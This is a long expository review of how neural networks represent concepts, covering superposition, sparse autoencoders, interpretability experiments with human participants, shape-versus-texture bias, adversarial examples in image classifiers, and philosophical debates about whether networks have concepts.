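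The layer still holds the information even though the read-out falls to ½. As long as at least one of the three features is absent, a later stage can recover the correct strengths by subtracting the lowest read-out from all three and dividing by 1.5, which turns ½, ½ and −1 into 1, 1 and 0. A simple read-out can therefore miss a feature that a more complicated one would find.

Whether a code has superposition also depends on which features we count. In the two-unit animal code, species and age have perpendicular directions. But if the features are the four animals, puppy and adult cat point in opposite directions, as do adult dog and kitten, so the vectors for a puppy and an adult cat shown together add up to (0, 0). Hinton pointed out that whether a code is "distributed" also depends on which features we count.

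### Rare features can share

Superposition is worthwhile when features rarely occur together. Shi and colleagues show this with two features that share one unit, which takes the value 1 for one feature and −1 for the other. Each feature is present with probability *p*, independently of the other. The code fails only when both are present, because they cancel and appear absent. Its average squared error is 2*p*². If the unit instead represents one feature perfectly and ignores the other, the error is *p*. For features present 1% of the time, these errors are 0.0002 and 0.01, so sharing the unit makes the error fifty times smaller.

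Elhage and colleagues checked whether training finds such arrangements. They gave small networks a list of feature strengths **x**, made them compress the list into fewer hidden units, and trained them to recover it:

**x**′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*W***x** + **b**)

The columns of *W* are the feature directions, and **b** adjusts each output. With five features and two hidden units, which features the network kept and how it arranged them depended on how often each feature was zero. When features were never zero, the network kept the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When they were zero 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Networks without the rectifier never stored more features than they had hidden units.

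These experiments show that superposition can occur, but the researchers chose the features and made them rare. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks. Shi and colleagues add that mixed units also appear in networks with spare capacity, and that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained network.

### Sparse autoencoders

In a real network, researchers don't know the directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder estimates them by learning to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write its two steps as

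**z** = σ(*W*_enc **h** + **b**_enc)

**ĥ** = *W*_dec **z** + **b**_dec

Here **h** is the activation vector from the original network. The list **z** has one coefficient for each learned direction, and the function σ makes most of them zero. The columns of *W*_dec are the directions, and **ĥ** is the reconstruction. Training reduces

loss = ‖**h** − **ĥ**‖² + α × penalty(**z**)

so the autoencoder has to reconstruct the vector accurately while using few coefficients. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest coefficients. The method builds on decades of work on sparse coding, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the study of what networks learn back to Hinton's work on distributed representations in 1986.

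Suppose most pictures in the three-feature example contain only a cat, only a car or only a tree. The activation vectors for these pictures lie along three lines from the origin. An autoencoder with three directions can place one along each line and reconstruct each of these vectors with a single coefficient.

The penalty can also produce directions the network itself doesn't use. If cats and cars often appear together, the vector (0, 1) is common. Building it from the cat and car directions takes two coefficients of 1, but a fourth direction for "cat with car" would need only one. The autoencoder then replaces two reusable parts with a single direction for the combination. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected to the same thing in networks with one unit per thought.

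An autoencoder can also introduce gaps in a category. Shi and colleagues describe a case that Chanin and colleagues found in the language model Gemma 2. One direction was active for words that begin with S but not for "short", because another direction specific to that word was active instead. A researcher might mistake this gap for an exception in the network's own category.

### Directions from chosen examples

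Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors, a method that starts with a concept the analyst chooses. Räz (2023) explains the procedure in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*. To look for stripes, the analyst collects striped pictures and a random set of other pictures, and records the network's activation vector for each. A simple program then finds the flat boundary that best separates the two groups of vectors. The concept activation vector is the direction perpendicular to that boundary. The analyst can check how closely it lines up with the direction for a class, such as zebras.

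This procedure returns a direction whatever pictures the analyst supplies. In a layer with 512 units, a flat boundary can separate almost any 50 pictures from almost any other 50, even if someone grouped them at random. Perfect separation of the original examples is therefore no evidence that the direction represents a concept, and the direction has to separate new pictures too.

Räz raises the problem that a set of examples is only part of a concept's extension, meaning all the things the concept applies to, so many concepts with different meanings can fit the same examples. Where people see an airplane, a network might respond to a shiny tube with horizontal bars.

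In the two-unit animal code, the choice of examples can determine which direction an analyst finds. With puppies as examples and adult cats as counterexamples, the resulting direction is (1, 0), whereas the direction for dogs is (1, 1) and the direction for young animals is (1, −1). An analyst looking for dogs and an analyst looking for young animals could choose the same pictures, get the same direction and give it different names. Adding adult dogs and kittens would separate the two concepts. Shiny tubes and airplanes are harder to separate with photographs, so Räz recommends using artificial pictures and combining several methods.

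Sparse autoencoders find directions without anyone choosing examples, but people still have to name those directions from pictures, so the objection also applies to the names. The objection doesn't show that networks lack concepts. Räz takes the problem from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who raised it about human language, and we normally credit other people with concepts despite it.

### Can people tell what a direction responds to?

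Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Local vs Distributed Representations*, tested whether people find directions easier to understand than units. They recruited 560 participants and analysed the answers of the 393 who passed their checks.

They took 80 units from the image classifier ResNet50. For each unit, they found the 300 images that activated it most and broke the layer's activations for those images into ten directions, using a technique that allows no negative numbers. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest. On each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated the unit or direction and nine that activated it least. The participant then chose which of two new images also activated it strongly, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

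| Version of the test | Single units | Directions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| Strong and weak images matched for category where possible | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| Synthesised images added | 74.1% | 80.0% |

Participants did better with directions than with single units in all three versions, and the advantage was larger in deeper layers. Setting a direction to zero also lowered the network's output score more than setting a unit to zero, except in the earliest block of layers. But participants still answered correctly about three-quarters of the time with single units, so the results don't suggest that units are meaningless.

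Participants can sometimes answer correctly without understanding the unit. If all the weak images show monkeys and so does one of the new images, the other new image is probably correct. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues measured this effect in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) by replacing the strong images with ones from the middle of the unit's ranking, which carry almost no information about what activates it. Participants still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% of the time for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer.

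The correction can change which network seems easier to understand. In an earlier study, Zimmermann and colleagues reported 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. ResNet-50 is 23 points above its new baseline, and ViT-B/32 is about 26 points above its own. The control didn't include the directions from 2024, so their baseline is unknown. But elimination probably doesn't explain the directions' advantage, because the gap was largest in the version designed to make elimination harder.

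### Pointing and describing

In their 2026 study, Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two images with two other tasks. They trained sparse autoencoders on six vision transformers and selected the directions that mattered most for classifying a fixed set of 559 photographs. For each direction, participants saw a synthesised image that activated it, nine photographs that activated it strongly, and heat maps showing where in those photographs it was active. The researchers analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 participants.

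In the pointing task, participants clicked where they expected the direction to be active in a new photograph. Let *p* be the share of the photograph where activation is no higher than at the clicked spot, and let *m* be the same share for the average activation. For clicks above the average, the score is

s = 0.5 + 0.5 (p − m)/(1 − m)

If *m* is 0.7 and *p* is 0.91, the score is 0.85. A click at the average level scores 0.5, and a click on the most active spot scores 1. This scale makes directions that are active in one small area comparable with more diffuse ones.

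In the other task, participants described in a few words what the direction represented. One score, computed with CLIP, measured how well the description matched the most active parts of the nine photographs. The chance level for this score was 0.19. Another score measured how similar different people's descriptions were.

| Model | Learned from | Pointing (out of 100) | Description matches images | Descriptions agree |
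|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (smaller) | Labelled images | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 |
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 |
| CLIP | Captioned images | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 |
| SigLIP | Captioned images | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 |

The last four are general-purpose models, and all scored below ViT-B, the model of the same size trained on labels. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, although it had the lowest scores for pointing and agreement, so people's confidence that they understand a feature is a poor guide to whether they do.

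Performance on three vision tasks didn't predict these scores. The best predictor was how narrowly a model's features concentrated on one part of the picture, although six models are too few to separate this from other differences between them. Colin and colleagues suggest that general-purpose models may develop features that are useful but hard for people to understand. Another possible explanation is that training on human labels pushes a network to learn categories that people already have words for. Still, participants located DINOv2's features much better than chance, so a network doesn't need labels or captions to develop features that people can at least partly recognise.

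### A name is not a shared concept

*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) explains that researchers measure people's judgments in tests like these because nobody can state necessary and sufficient conditions for many ordinary categories. Those judgments show that people have a concept that fits the pictures, but not that the network has the same one.

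The tests mostly use pictures that activate a direction strongly. The Monarch butterfly unit in AlexNet would pass easily on such pictures, though it makes many errors on others. People can also learn to pick out patterns they have no word for, such as sharp detail next to a smooth blur. Colin and colleagues (2024) call the choice between two images only a loose proxy for interpretability, since people can group images correctly without being able to explain what connects them.

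People also find patterns readily. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues on the language model BERT, in which people looked for a common theme in the sentences that most activated a unit or a random direction. They found one in 80% of the sets for units and 82% of the sets for random directions, compared with 14% of sets of randomly chosen sentences. In AlexNet, however, randomly rotating the axes removed most of the matches with human concepts. The difference may depend on the layer, since there may be nothing in BERT's final layer that favours its units' axes over other directions.

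To share people's concept of a dog, a network would have to respond to typical dogs, treat borderline cases such as wolves roughly as people do, and use the same representation to draw conclusions about dogs.

### Conceptual units on new axes

The finding that concepts correspond to directions across many units supports Smolensky's view that a concept is a pattern over many units. But a unit that responds to both cats and cars mixes two ordinary concepts. It is not subconceptual in the way his examples are, because its meaning is no finer than "cat".

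A direction for cats is also very close to the conceptual unit that Smolensky rejected. If we describe a layer by an autoencoder's coefficients, we get one number for cats and another for cars, as if each had its own unit. Elhage and colleagues suggest that a trained network may approximate a much larger one with a separate unit for every feature. Smolensky thought that units that perform simple operations would need complicated meanings, but in the three-feature example, a weighted sum and a rectifier are enough to read out "cat".

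The new axes don't fully restore the view Smolensky rejected, which also treated weights as associations between concepts. They don't refute his claim that descriptions in terms of concepts are usually incomplete or approximate, either. The autoencoders in the 2026 vision study accounted for between 71% and 90% of the variation in activations. In a report cited by Shi and colleagues, Ameisen and colleagues applied a related method with 10 million features to a language model, and 39% of the influence from input to output ran through activity the method couldn't explain. Smolensky would expect these gaps, but better methods might shrink them, and some of the features found so far have no ordinary name.

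### Training the autoencoder again

If directions are the network's own conceptual units, a second autoencoder trained on the same network should find them again. Paulo and Belrose (*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, 2025) tested this by changing only the random starting weights. They counted a direction as shared if its match in the other run had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of at most about 46 degrees). That is close in a space with hundreds of dimensions, where random directions are nearly perpendicular.

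The runs shared 42% of their directions for Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30% for the larger Llama 3 8B. Some of the unshared directions had clear, accurate descriptions, so a direction that people can name may still depend on the run that found it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that autoencoders usefully divide up the activation space but do not give a complete list of the features a network uses.

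Later results are more encouraging but vary widely. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. On average, a direction had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another run, but most appeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. In the six vision transformers, between 50% and 84% of directions reappeared, under a looser standard that allows angles of up to 60 degrees between matching directions. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% reappeared when an autoencoder could use 64 directions at once, 56% with 128 and almost none with 256. Whether the directions look like stable parts of the network can therefore depend on how many the researcher allows the autoencoder to use at once.

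Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable directions as stable ones from GPT-2, because the unstable ones were active less often, and this still did less damage to the network's predictions. Automatic descriptions mentioned fragments of words for 39% of the unstable directions and 11% of the stable ones. The stable directions more often concerned phrases or broader meanings.

The unstable directions also tended to lie in the same region of the activation space in every run. Two runs can produce different axes for the same plane, just as we could describe the four animals by species and age or by the original two units. The plane is then a property of the network, but the axes we name depend partly on the autoencoder.

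There is less evidence about whether different networks share directions. Two networks could both represent cats, cars and trees but have different angles between the directions for these concepts, which would make the networks look less alike than they are. Shi and colleagues report work by Liu and colleagues in which vision and language networks matched more closely when compared by features extracted with autoencoders than by raw activations. This suggests that different networks share some features, but any errors the autoencoders make also affect the comparison.

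### Days on a circle

Some concepts may not correspond to single directions at all. Imagine the seven days of the week spaced evenly around a circle, with day *k* at

(cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7)

If the days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, moving two days forward is a turn of about 103 degrees, whatever the starting day. Seven perpendicular directions would not encode the order of the days, because every day would be equally far from every other.

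Shi and colleagues report that Engels and colleagues found circles for days and months in the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, copying only the circular part of the activity from one prompt to another had most of the effect of copying the whole layer, so the circle carries information that affects the answer. GPT-2 also has clear circles but answered only 8 of 49 questions about days correctly, so a network can contain a neat representation of the week and be unable to use it. The circles may also arise from more basic features, since Prieto and colleagues produced a similar circle by compressing twelve separate but correlated features.

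A sparse autoencoder tends to cover a curve with many short, overlapping pieces. Bhalla and colleagues found this in Llama 3.1 8B. Among the directions that represented years, some responded to a decade and others to the final digit. This resembles coarse coding, in which units respond to wide, overlapping zones. "The 1980s" could be an accurate name for one of these directions, but it would leave out how that decade relates to the ones before and after.

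## Whether vision networks rely on the features people rely on

A direction that tracks cats in ordinary photographs could depend on their outline, their fur or the sofa they are lying on. Researchers test which cues matter by making pictures in which the cues conflict.

### A cat with an elephant's skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used a program that redraws one picture in the style of another. It gave them 1,280 pictures in which an object had the shape of one category and the texture of a different one, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories. Four networks classified the same pictures. The score counts only answers that match the shape or the texture:

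shape bias = n_shape / (n_shape + n_texture)

People chose the shape in 95.9% of these answers. The corresponding figures for the networks were 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. ResNet-50 labelled the cat an Indian elephant, and none of its three most likely classes was a kind of cat.

A network can do well on ImageNet without learning much about overall shape. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that can only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which are far too small to show an animal's outline. The right class was still among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs.

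Geirhos and colleagues then repainted the whole of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class. The patch network's score fell to 10.0%. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures reached 79.0%, and its shape bias rose from 22% to 81%. The network's design was the same, so the original bias toward texture came largely from the pictures. Ordinary photographs can be sorted by either shape or texture, and the labels don't indicate which one people use.

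### Problems with the conflict test

The shape-bias score ignores answers that match neither cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a network that gets the shape right 8% of the time and the texture right 2% of the time scores the same as one that gets them right 80% and 20% of the time. When they let networks choose among all of ImageNet's classes, average accuracy on the conflict pictures was 4% for shape and 21% for texture, so most answers matched neither.

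The pictures also favour texture, because it fills the background as well as the object. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that networks' shape scores rise when the texture is removed from the background, although the shape stays the same. The human scores may be too high for another reason. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) note in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that people answered by clicking on icons showing the outlines of the categories, which may have encouraged them to go by shape.

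Kim and colleagues replaced the conflict pictures with separate pictures for each cue. Ten classes, such as clocks, tested shape, and ten others, such as strawberries, tested texture. Each picture's score is 1 divided by the position of the right class in the network's ranking, so first place scores 1 and fourth place scores ¼. By this measure, ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49, where 0.5 means no preference. It had been 0.77 with the conflict pictures.

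The two results are compatible, because a network might recognise a clock by its shape when shape is the only cue and still rely on texture when the two conflict. The new test shows that ResNet-50 can use shape, which weakens the claim that it recognises objects by texture alone. The test does not show which cue the network relies on when a photograph contains both.

### Do newer networks see more as people do?

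Burgert and colleagues instead damaged one cue at a time. They disrupted shape by cutting pictures into a grid and shuffling the pieces, or texture by smoothing away its fine detail. A 3-by-3 grid mainly disrupts overall shape, and a 6-by-6 grid also disrupts the shapes of parts. Twenty people and twelve networks classified the altered pictures. The table gives their accuracy as a share of their accuracy on the undamaged pictures.

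| | Shuffled 3 × 3 | Shuffled 6 × 6 | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The older ResNet-50's performance dropped most under the finer shuffling, even though this leaves the texture inside each piece intact. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network relied mainly on the shapes of small parts. Better training removed much of this weakness without changing the network's design, and the results for CLIP, which was trained on captioned images, were very close to people's.

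Similar accuracy on damaged pictures is weak evidence that networks and people use similar cues. A ResNet-50 had classified most of the pictures with high confidence, and people recognised nearly all of them. Easy pictures contain many cues, so two systems can lose the same amount of accuracy while relying on different cues.

Other recent results also show that reliance on texture depends on training. In the test by Kim and colleagues, every version of DINOv2 and of OpenCLIP, an open counterpart of CLIP, relied more on shape than on texture. But *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard networks trained on a smaller collection still relied mostly on texture when a picture's shape and texture conflicted, and that adding language guidance during training shifted them towards shape.

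A harder test uses scenes whose parts together form a large hidden shape, which people find easily. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) tested a range of models on 6,874 such pictures. ResNet-50 named the hidden shape in 8.7% of them, GPT-4o in 15.2% and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 21.2%. A ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures named it in only 14.3%, although such networks do well on the conflict test. A high shape bias can therefore come from ignoring texture rather than from recognizing how parts make up a whole.

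A ResNet-50 trained by Lu and colleagues had the best score, 36.2%. Its training pictures imitated the development of human sight, starting blurred, grey and low in contrast and gradually becoming clear. In a version trained on 1.5 million pictures, this training raised the shape bias from 0.34 to 0.90. Most of the improvement came from contrast. Gradually increasing contrast alone gave a shape bias of 0.73, while gradually increasing sharpness alone gave 0.41.

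*Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that the models it tested recognised the shapes of familiar objects much better than abstract shapes, while people were almost perfect at both. Those models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are several generations old by late 2026, so their scores may not reflect how well current models do. By 2025, the best networks nearly matched people on damaged photographs of everyday objects, but not on shapes without familiar parts.

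### Tiny changes that flip a label

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually too slightly for people to notice, so that a network misclassifies it. The method for making one resembles the method for synthesising images that strongly activate a unit, except that it raises the network's score for a wrong class and keeps the image within a small distance of the original.

Tiny changes to a picture can have a large effect when they add up across many pixels. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of 10,000 pixels, where each weight is 0.01 or −0.01 and brightness runs from 0 to 1. Raising every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowering every other pixel by 0.01 adds only 0.0001 per pixel, but 1 in total. The altered picture looks the same to a person. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the total by about 0.01, a hundredth as much.

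Human-like training makes networks less vulnerable to adversarial attacks, but not immune. Under the strongest version of one such attack, the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 fell to 11%, while a network that Lu and colleagues trained on pictures that gradually became clearer was still 39% accurate. The most common defence, adversarial training, applies such attacks to the training pictures and teaches the network to classify them correctly.

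### Useful features that people cannot see

It is natural to think of adversarial examples as malfunctions. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many of them exploit patterns that really do predict the label. Suppose the task is to tell cats from dogs, with the label *y* equal to 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. A feature is any function *f* that assigns a number to a picture. It is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

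E[y f(x)] > 0

Here E means the average over pictures. The feature is also robust if it still agrees after the worst allowed change δ:

E[min_δ y f(x + δ)] > 0

As an invented example, suppose the shape of the ears has an average agreement of 0.8, which small changes can lower by at most 0.1. A faint pattern spread over thousands of pixels has an average agreement of 0.9, but small changes can lower it by 2. The ears are robust because their agreement stays positive, at 0.7 or higher, while the pattern's can fall to −1.1. Ordinary training rewards only correct answers on unaltered pictures, so it does not favor the ears over the pattern.

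Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such patterns exist in real photographs. They took each picture in a training set, chose a new class at random, altered the picture slightly until a network assigned it to that class, and gave it the new label. To a person, the pictures looked almost unchanged but had the wrong labels, so a dog might be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures still classified unaltered ones with good accuracy. It could hardly have learned to recognise cats from anything people could see, because the animals visible in its training pictures were almost unrelated to the labels.

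In another version, the labels were wrong in a consistent way, so every cat might be labelled "deer" and every deer "dog". A network that learned from the visible animals would then call ordinary cats deer. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated both versions and confirmed that networks could still generalise to ordinary pictures, even when the visible features consistently pointed to the wrong class.

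But Crawford and colleagues also found another kind of adversarial example, which they call adversarial bugs. They attacked one network and checked whether the altered pictures also affected four copies trained from different random weights. A change that exploits a pattern in the data should affect the copies too, so a change that affects only the attacked network probably exploits an accident of that network's weights.

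When Crawford and colleagues randomly flipped, cropped, slightly rotated or recoloured the pictures, ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time. Examples designed not to affect other copies of the network kept theirs only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% went back to the right class. The weakest attacks produced many bugs, while stronger ones mostly exploited predictive patterns.

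*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful even the predictive patterns are. If they were as useful as ordinary features, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone. The experiment with wrong labels tests only whether a network can use them to predict one set of labels, which is a much lower standard.

### Pictures that match only for a network

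An adversarial example looks the same to people as the original picture, but a network classifies it differently. A network can also represent two pictures almost identically when they look different to people. Ilyas and colleagues started with one picture and altered it until its activation vector in a network's last hidden layer closely matched that of an unrelated picture. The result still looked more like the starting picture to people. If the first picture showed a ship and the second a cat, the network would represent the altered ship almost exactly as it represented the cat.

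Some matches of this kind are unavoidable. A unit that adds the brightness of two pixels gives the same output for (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), and a network that recognises cats anywhere in a picture has to ignore their position. Buckner calls this tolerance to irrelevant variation "abstraction". But a network that abstracted as people do would ignore differences between cats while still distinguishing a cat from a ship.

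Ilyas and colleagues then made matching pictures with an adversarially trained network. These did resemble the intended pictures in content, and a new network trained on them in the ordinary way became more resistant to attack. But in Crawford and colleagues' replication, a network trained on such pictures kept only 2.0% accuracy under an attack that left an adversarially trained network with 61.6%. Adversarial training brings a network's features closer to those people use, but the pictures made with such a network still contain patterns people can't see.

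Networks also assign some pictures to a familiar class with over 99% confidence when people see nothing in particular in them. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues cite such pictures in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* as part of a broad case against the view that deep networks are the best available models of how people recognise objects.

### Two clocks and a misleading pixel

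The opposing case rests largely on the finding that some networks predict people's mistakes and the activity of visual areas of the brain better than other models do. Bowers and colleagues reply that one system can predict another without working in the same way, and borrow the example of a digital clock that perfectly predicts a mechanical one. An experiment could tell the clocks apart, since removing a battery would stop only the digital one. They want researchers to run similar experiments on networks, changing one thing about a picture and checking whether networks and people respond alike.

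They support this with experiments in which the position of a small patch of pixels indicated the class of a photograph. Networks learned to use the patch and ignored the object. Marin Dujmović and colleagues then compared such a network with recordings from a monkey's visual cortex by checking whether both responded similarly to the same pairs of pictures. When they placed patches close together for classes that produced similar responses in the monkey's brain, the network matched the brain as well as networks trained normally on photographs did, even though it recognised no objects.

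Bowers and colleagues also criticise Brain-Score, a public ranking of models by how well they predict brain activity and behaviour. When they wrote, its scores for one high-level visual area relied on data from only three monkeys. Scores on two of its tests for an early visual area had a correlation of only 0.42, and one network ranked in the top ten on the first test and below 110th on the second.

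Networks often did worse in controlled experiments. In one, people learned objects made of connected lines and rarely confused an object with a version in which one line had moved from above its neighbour to below it. Networks did confuse the two, even after training on such relations. In another experiment, people and networks learned new objects that they could identify by shape or by the colour of one segment. People relied on shape, while networks relied on colour. Even a network that had first learned to prefer shape, and had 49 of its 50 layers frozen, relied on colour, so a preference for shape in one task need not carry over to the next.

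### Are networks one hypothesis or many?

Twenty-nine commentaries accompanied the article. Perhaps the strongest reply was that deep networks can express many different hypotheses about vision. If a ResNet-50 trained on labelled photographs ignores how parts are arranged, that counts against this network as a model of people, but not against networks with other designs, tasks or training pictures. The network trained on gradually clearing pictures, for example, expresses the hypothesis that poor contrast in infancy helps people learn to rely on shape, and changing contrast and sharpness separately tests it.

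Other commentators blamed the failures on training data and learning algorithms, or argued that a serious model of vision has to work on actual images and that the field needs a common way to score models. Many psychological theories start from a description of an object's parts, so nobody can test them on an arbitrary photograph. Bowers and colleagues had already argued that insisting on photographs excludes the theories that best explain the experiments.

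In their published answer, the critics agreed that deep networks would have a role in modelling human vision. They still disputed how to measure the networks' resemblance to it and whether the evidence justified the claims made for existing networks. The reply that networks are a language for expressing hypotheses doesn't settle that dispute. If networks can express many hypotheses, neither a failure nor a high score by one network shows whether networks in general work like people.

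The critics are right that prediction alone can't establish a shared mechanism, but controlled experiments can also mislead. For example, the results of the test with conflicting shape and texture changed with the background of the pictures and the way researchers scored the answers. Evidence of a similarity or difference is more convincing when several kinds of manipulation give the same result, as they do for the difficulty that many networks have with the arrangement of parts.

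### Stand-ins for concepts

Differences like these led the philosopher Florian Boge to propose a middle position between saying that networks have concepts and saying that they only fit curves to data. In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (2024), he proposes that networks develop functional concept proxies. A proxy plays the same causal role as a concept in some set of tasks but fails to in at least one task outside that set. For example, a structure that leads a network to label dogs correctly might be useless for predicting how a dog would behave.

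Boge starts from a modest account of concepts, on which many animals could have them. He describes a dog that treats a second dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat, and a third dog only as a threat. The first dog seems to combine its ideas of particular dogs with its ideas of partners and threats. Concepts in this sense are fairly stable, can change with experience, and connect to other concepts. For example, a biology student's idea of epigenetics may begin as little more than a word and gain connections over years.

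Boge doubts that networks trained to minimise one fixed measure of error learn the connections between concepts. A network might label dogs without connecting them to legs, fur and ears, and then fail in a new situation where that connection matters. He also thinks having a concept may require consciousness, but his argument about missing connections doesn't depend on this. He takes adversarial examples as more direct evidence, because they cast doubt on whether a network's patterns of activity mean what people take them to mean.

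The definition of a proxy is very permissive. Boge accepts that an automatic door with an electric eye presumably has a proxy for a person, though only because its designers built it in. People's concepts also fail in some tasks. For example, a child who knows what dogs are may call a wolf a dog. Whether something counts as a proxy or a concept therefore depends on which failures matter. The case for saying that a model has a proxy rather than a concept is strong for a classifier that only labels photographs, and weaker for a model that can also answer questions about dogs and plan around them. Boge expected that systems with several kinds of input might make it easier to argue that networks have concepts.

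On this account, López-Rubio's argument that human categories are in the data could explain how a network gets a proxy for "dog", but not how it would get the connections that make a concept.

### Patterns foreign to people

Boge also describes a case in which a network does better than people because it has found real, general features for which people have no concept. He calls this the Actually Smart Hans problem, after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was really reacting to its questioner's body language. His main example is AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins very accurately but does not explain how a protein's sequence relates to its structure.

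Buckner suggests that some of the features adversarial examples exploit may be real patterns in the world that people can't perceive, while others may be artefacts of the way networks process images. A network that uses one of these real patterns isn't making a mistake just because people can't see the pattern.

The experiments with copies of a network can partly distinguish these cases. A change that affects only one network probably exploits an artefact. A feature that affects many networks and predicts the labels of new pictures must reflect something in the pictures, but it could still come from the camera, image compression or the way people chose the photographs. Researchers would need to test the feature on pictures of cats from other sources to find out whether it belongs to cats.

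If Buckner is right, a concept's presence in the data can't by itself explain why a network learned it, because the data also contain predictive patterns that match no human concept. The experiments on texture suggest that the look of the training pictures also matters, because it determined whether the same ResNet-50 design came to rely mostly on texture or mostly on shape.

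## Whether networks and people find the same things alike

Two systems can rely on different evidence and still agree about which things are alike. A network that recognises dogs by their fur and a person who recognises them by their outline might both represent dogs as more similar to wolves than to buses. Researchers can look for such agreement by comparing relations between whole activation vectors, so they don't need to find a unit or direction that represents dogs.

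### Concepts as positions in a space

The philosopher Paul Churchland built a theory of meaning on such relations. He proposed that two concepts are similar if they occupy nearby positions in an activation space. He illustrated this with a space of faces, which has an axis for each property that affects how alike two faces look. In *How Can I Know What You Think?*, Laakso and Cottrell (1998) think the proposal explains a good deal, including why different people give similar ratings of how alike things are and why people identify a word faster after a related one.

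In 1992, Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore raised an objection to comparing representations across people. Closeness makes sense within one space, but two people have different numbers of neurons with different connections, so their spaces have different axes. To say that two spaces are the same, we would have to say which axes have the same meaning, and sameness of meaning is what the theory was supposed to explain.

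Laakso and Cottrell argue that two networks' activation spaces can be compared without matching their axes. They show both networks the same *m* stimuli and calculate the distance between every pair of activation vectors within each network. This gives two lists of *m*(*m* − 1)/2 distances, and the correlation between the lists measures how similar the two spaces are. Rotating a space or enlarging it uniformly doesn't change this correlation.

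Laakso and Cottrell tried this on networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They gave the networks the samples in four formats, which they compare to the senses of different species. One format gave 12 light readings as decimals, another wrote the same readings as 96 binary digits, and a third spread each reading over five units. The last format gave only the sample's number in the list, from 001 to 627. Because the list was sorted by colour, the number still carried some information about the answer.

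Each network had three hidden units. Correlations between networks with the same input format but different starting weights were always above 0.87. Across the three formats based on light readings, the correlations were above 0.8. Some of that agreement was already in the inputs, since the decimal and spread-out formats had a correlation of nearly 1 before any training. The binary format is a better test because its inputs correlated at only about 0.6 with the other two.

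Another experiment varied the number of hidden units from three to ten. The average correlation between these networks was 0.934, although their hidden distances had a correlation of only about 0.23 with the distances between the light readings they received. So different numbers of neurons need not prevent networks from having similar representations, at least when the networks are small and learn the same task. But when Laakso and Cottrell compared networks that received light readings with networks that received list numbers, the correlation was only about 0.3, which they attribute to a shorter training period. The result is still awkward because these "species" had the most different senses, and both had learned to apply the same five labels.

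### What the distances leave out

Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, reply that comparing activation spaces means comparing brain states, which has nothing in particular to do with meaning. An axis of an activation space records how active one neuron is, while an axis of a space of meanings would record a property such as hardness. In one of their examples, one person places rocks by hardness, colour and weight. Another gives rocks the same values on these three axes but also thinks that rocks are more animate than turtles. The first person's space fits inside the second's, yet their concepts of a rock seem very different.

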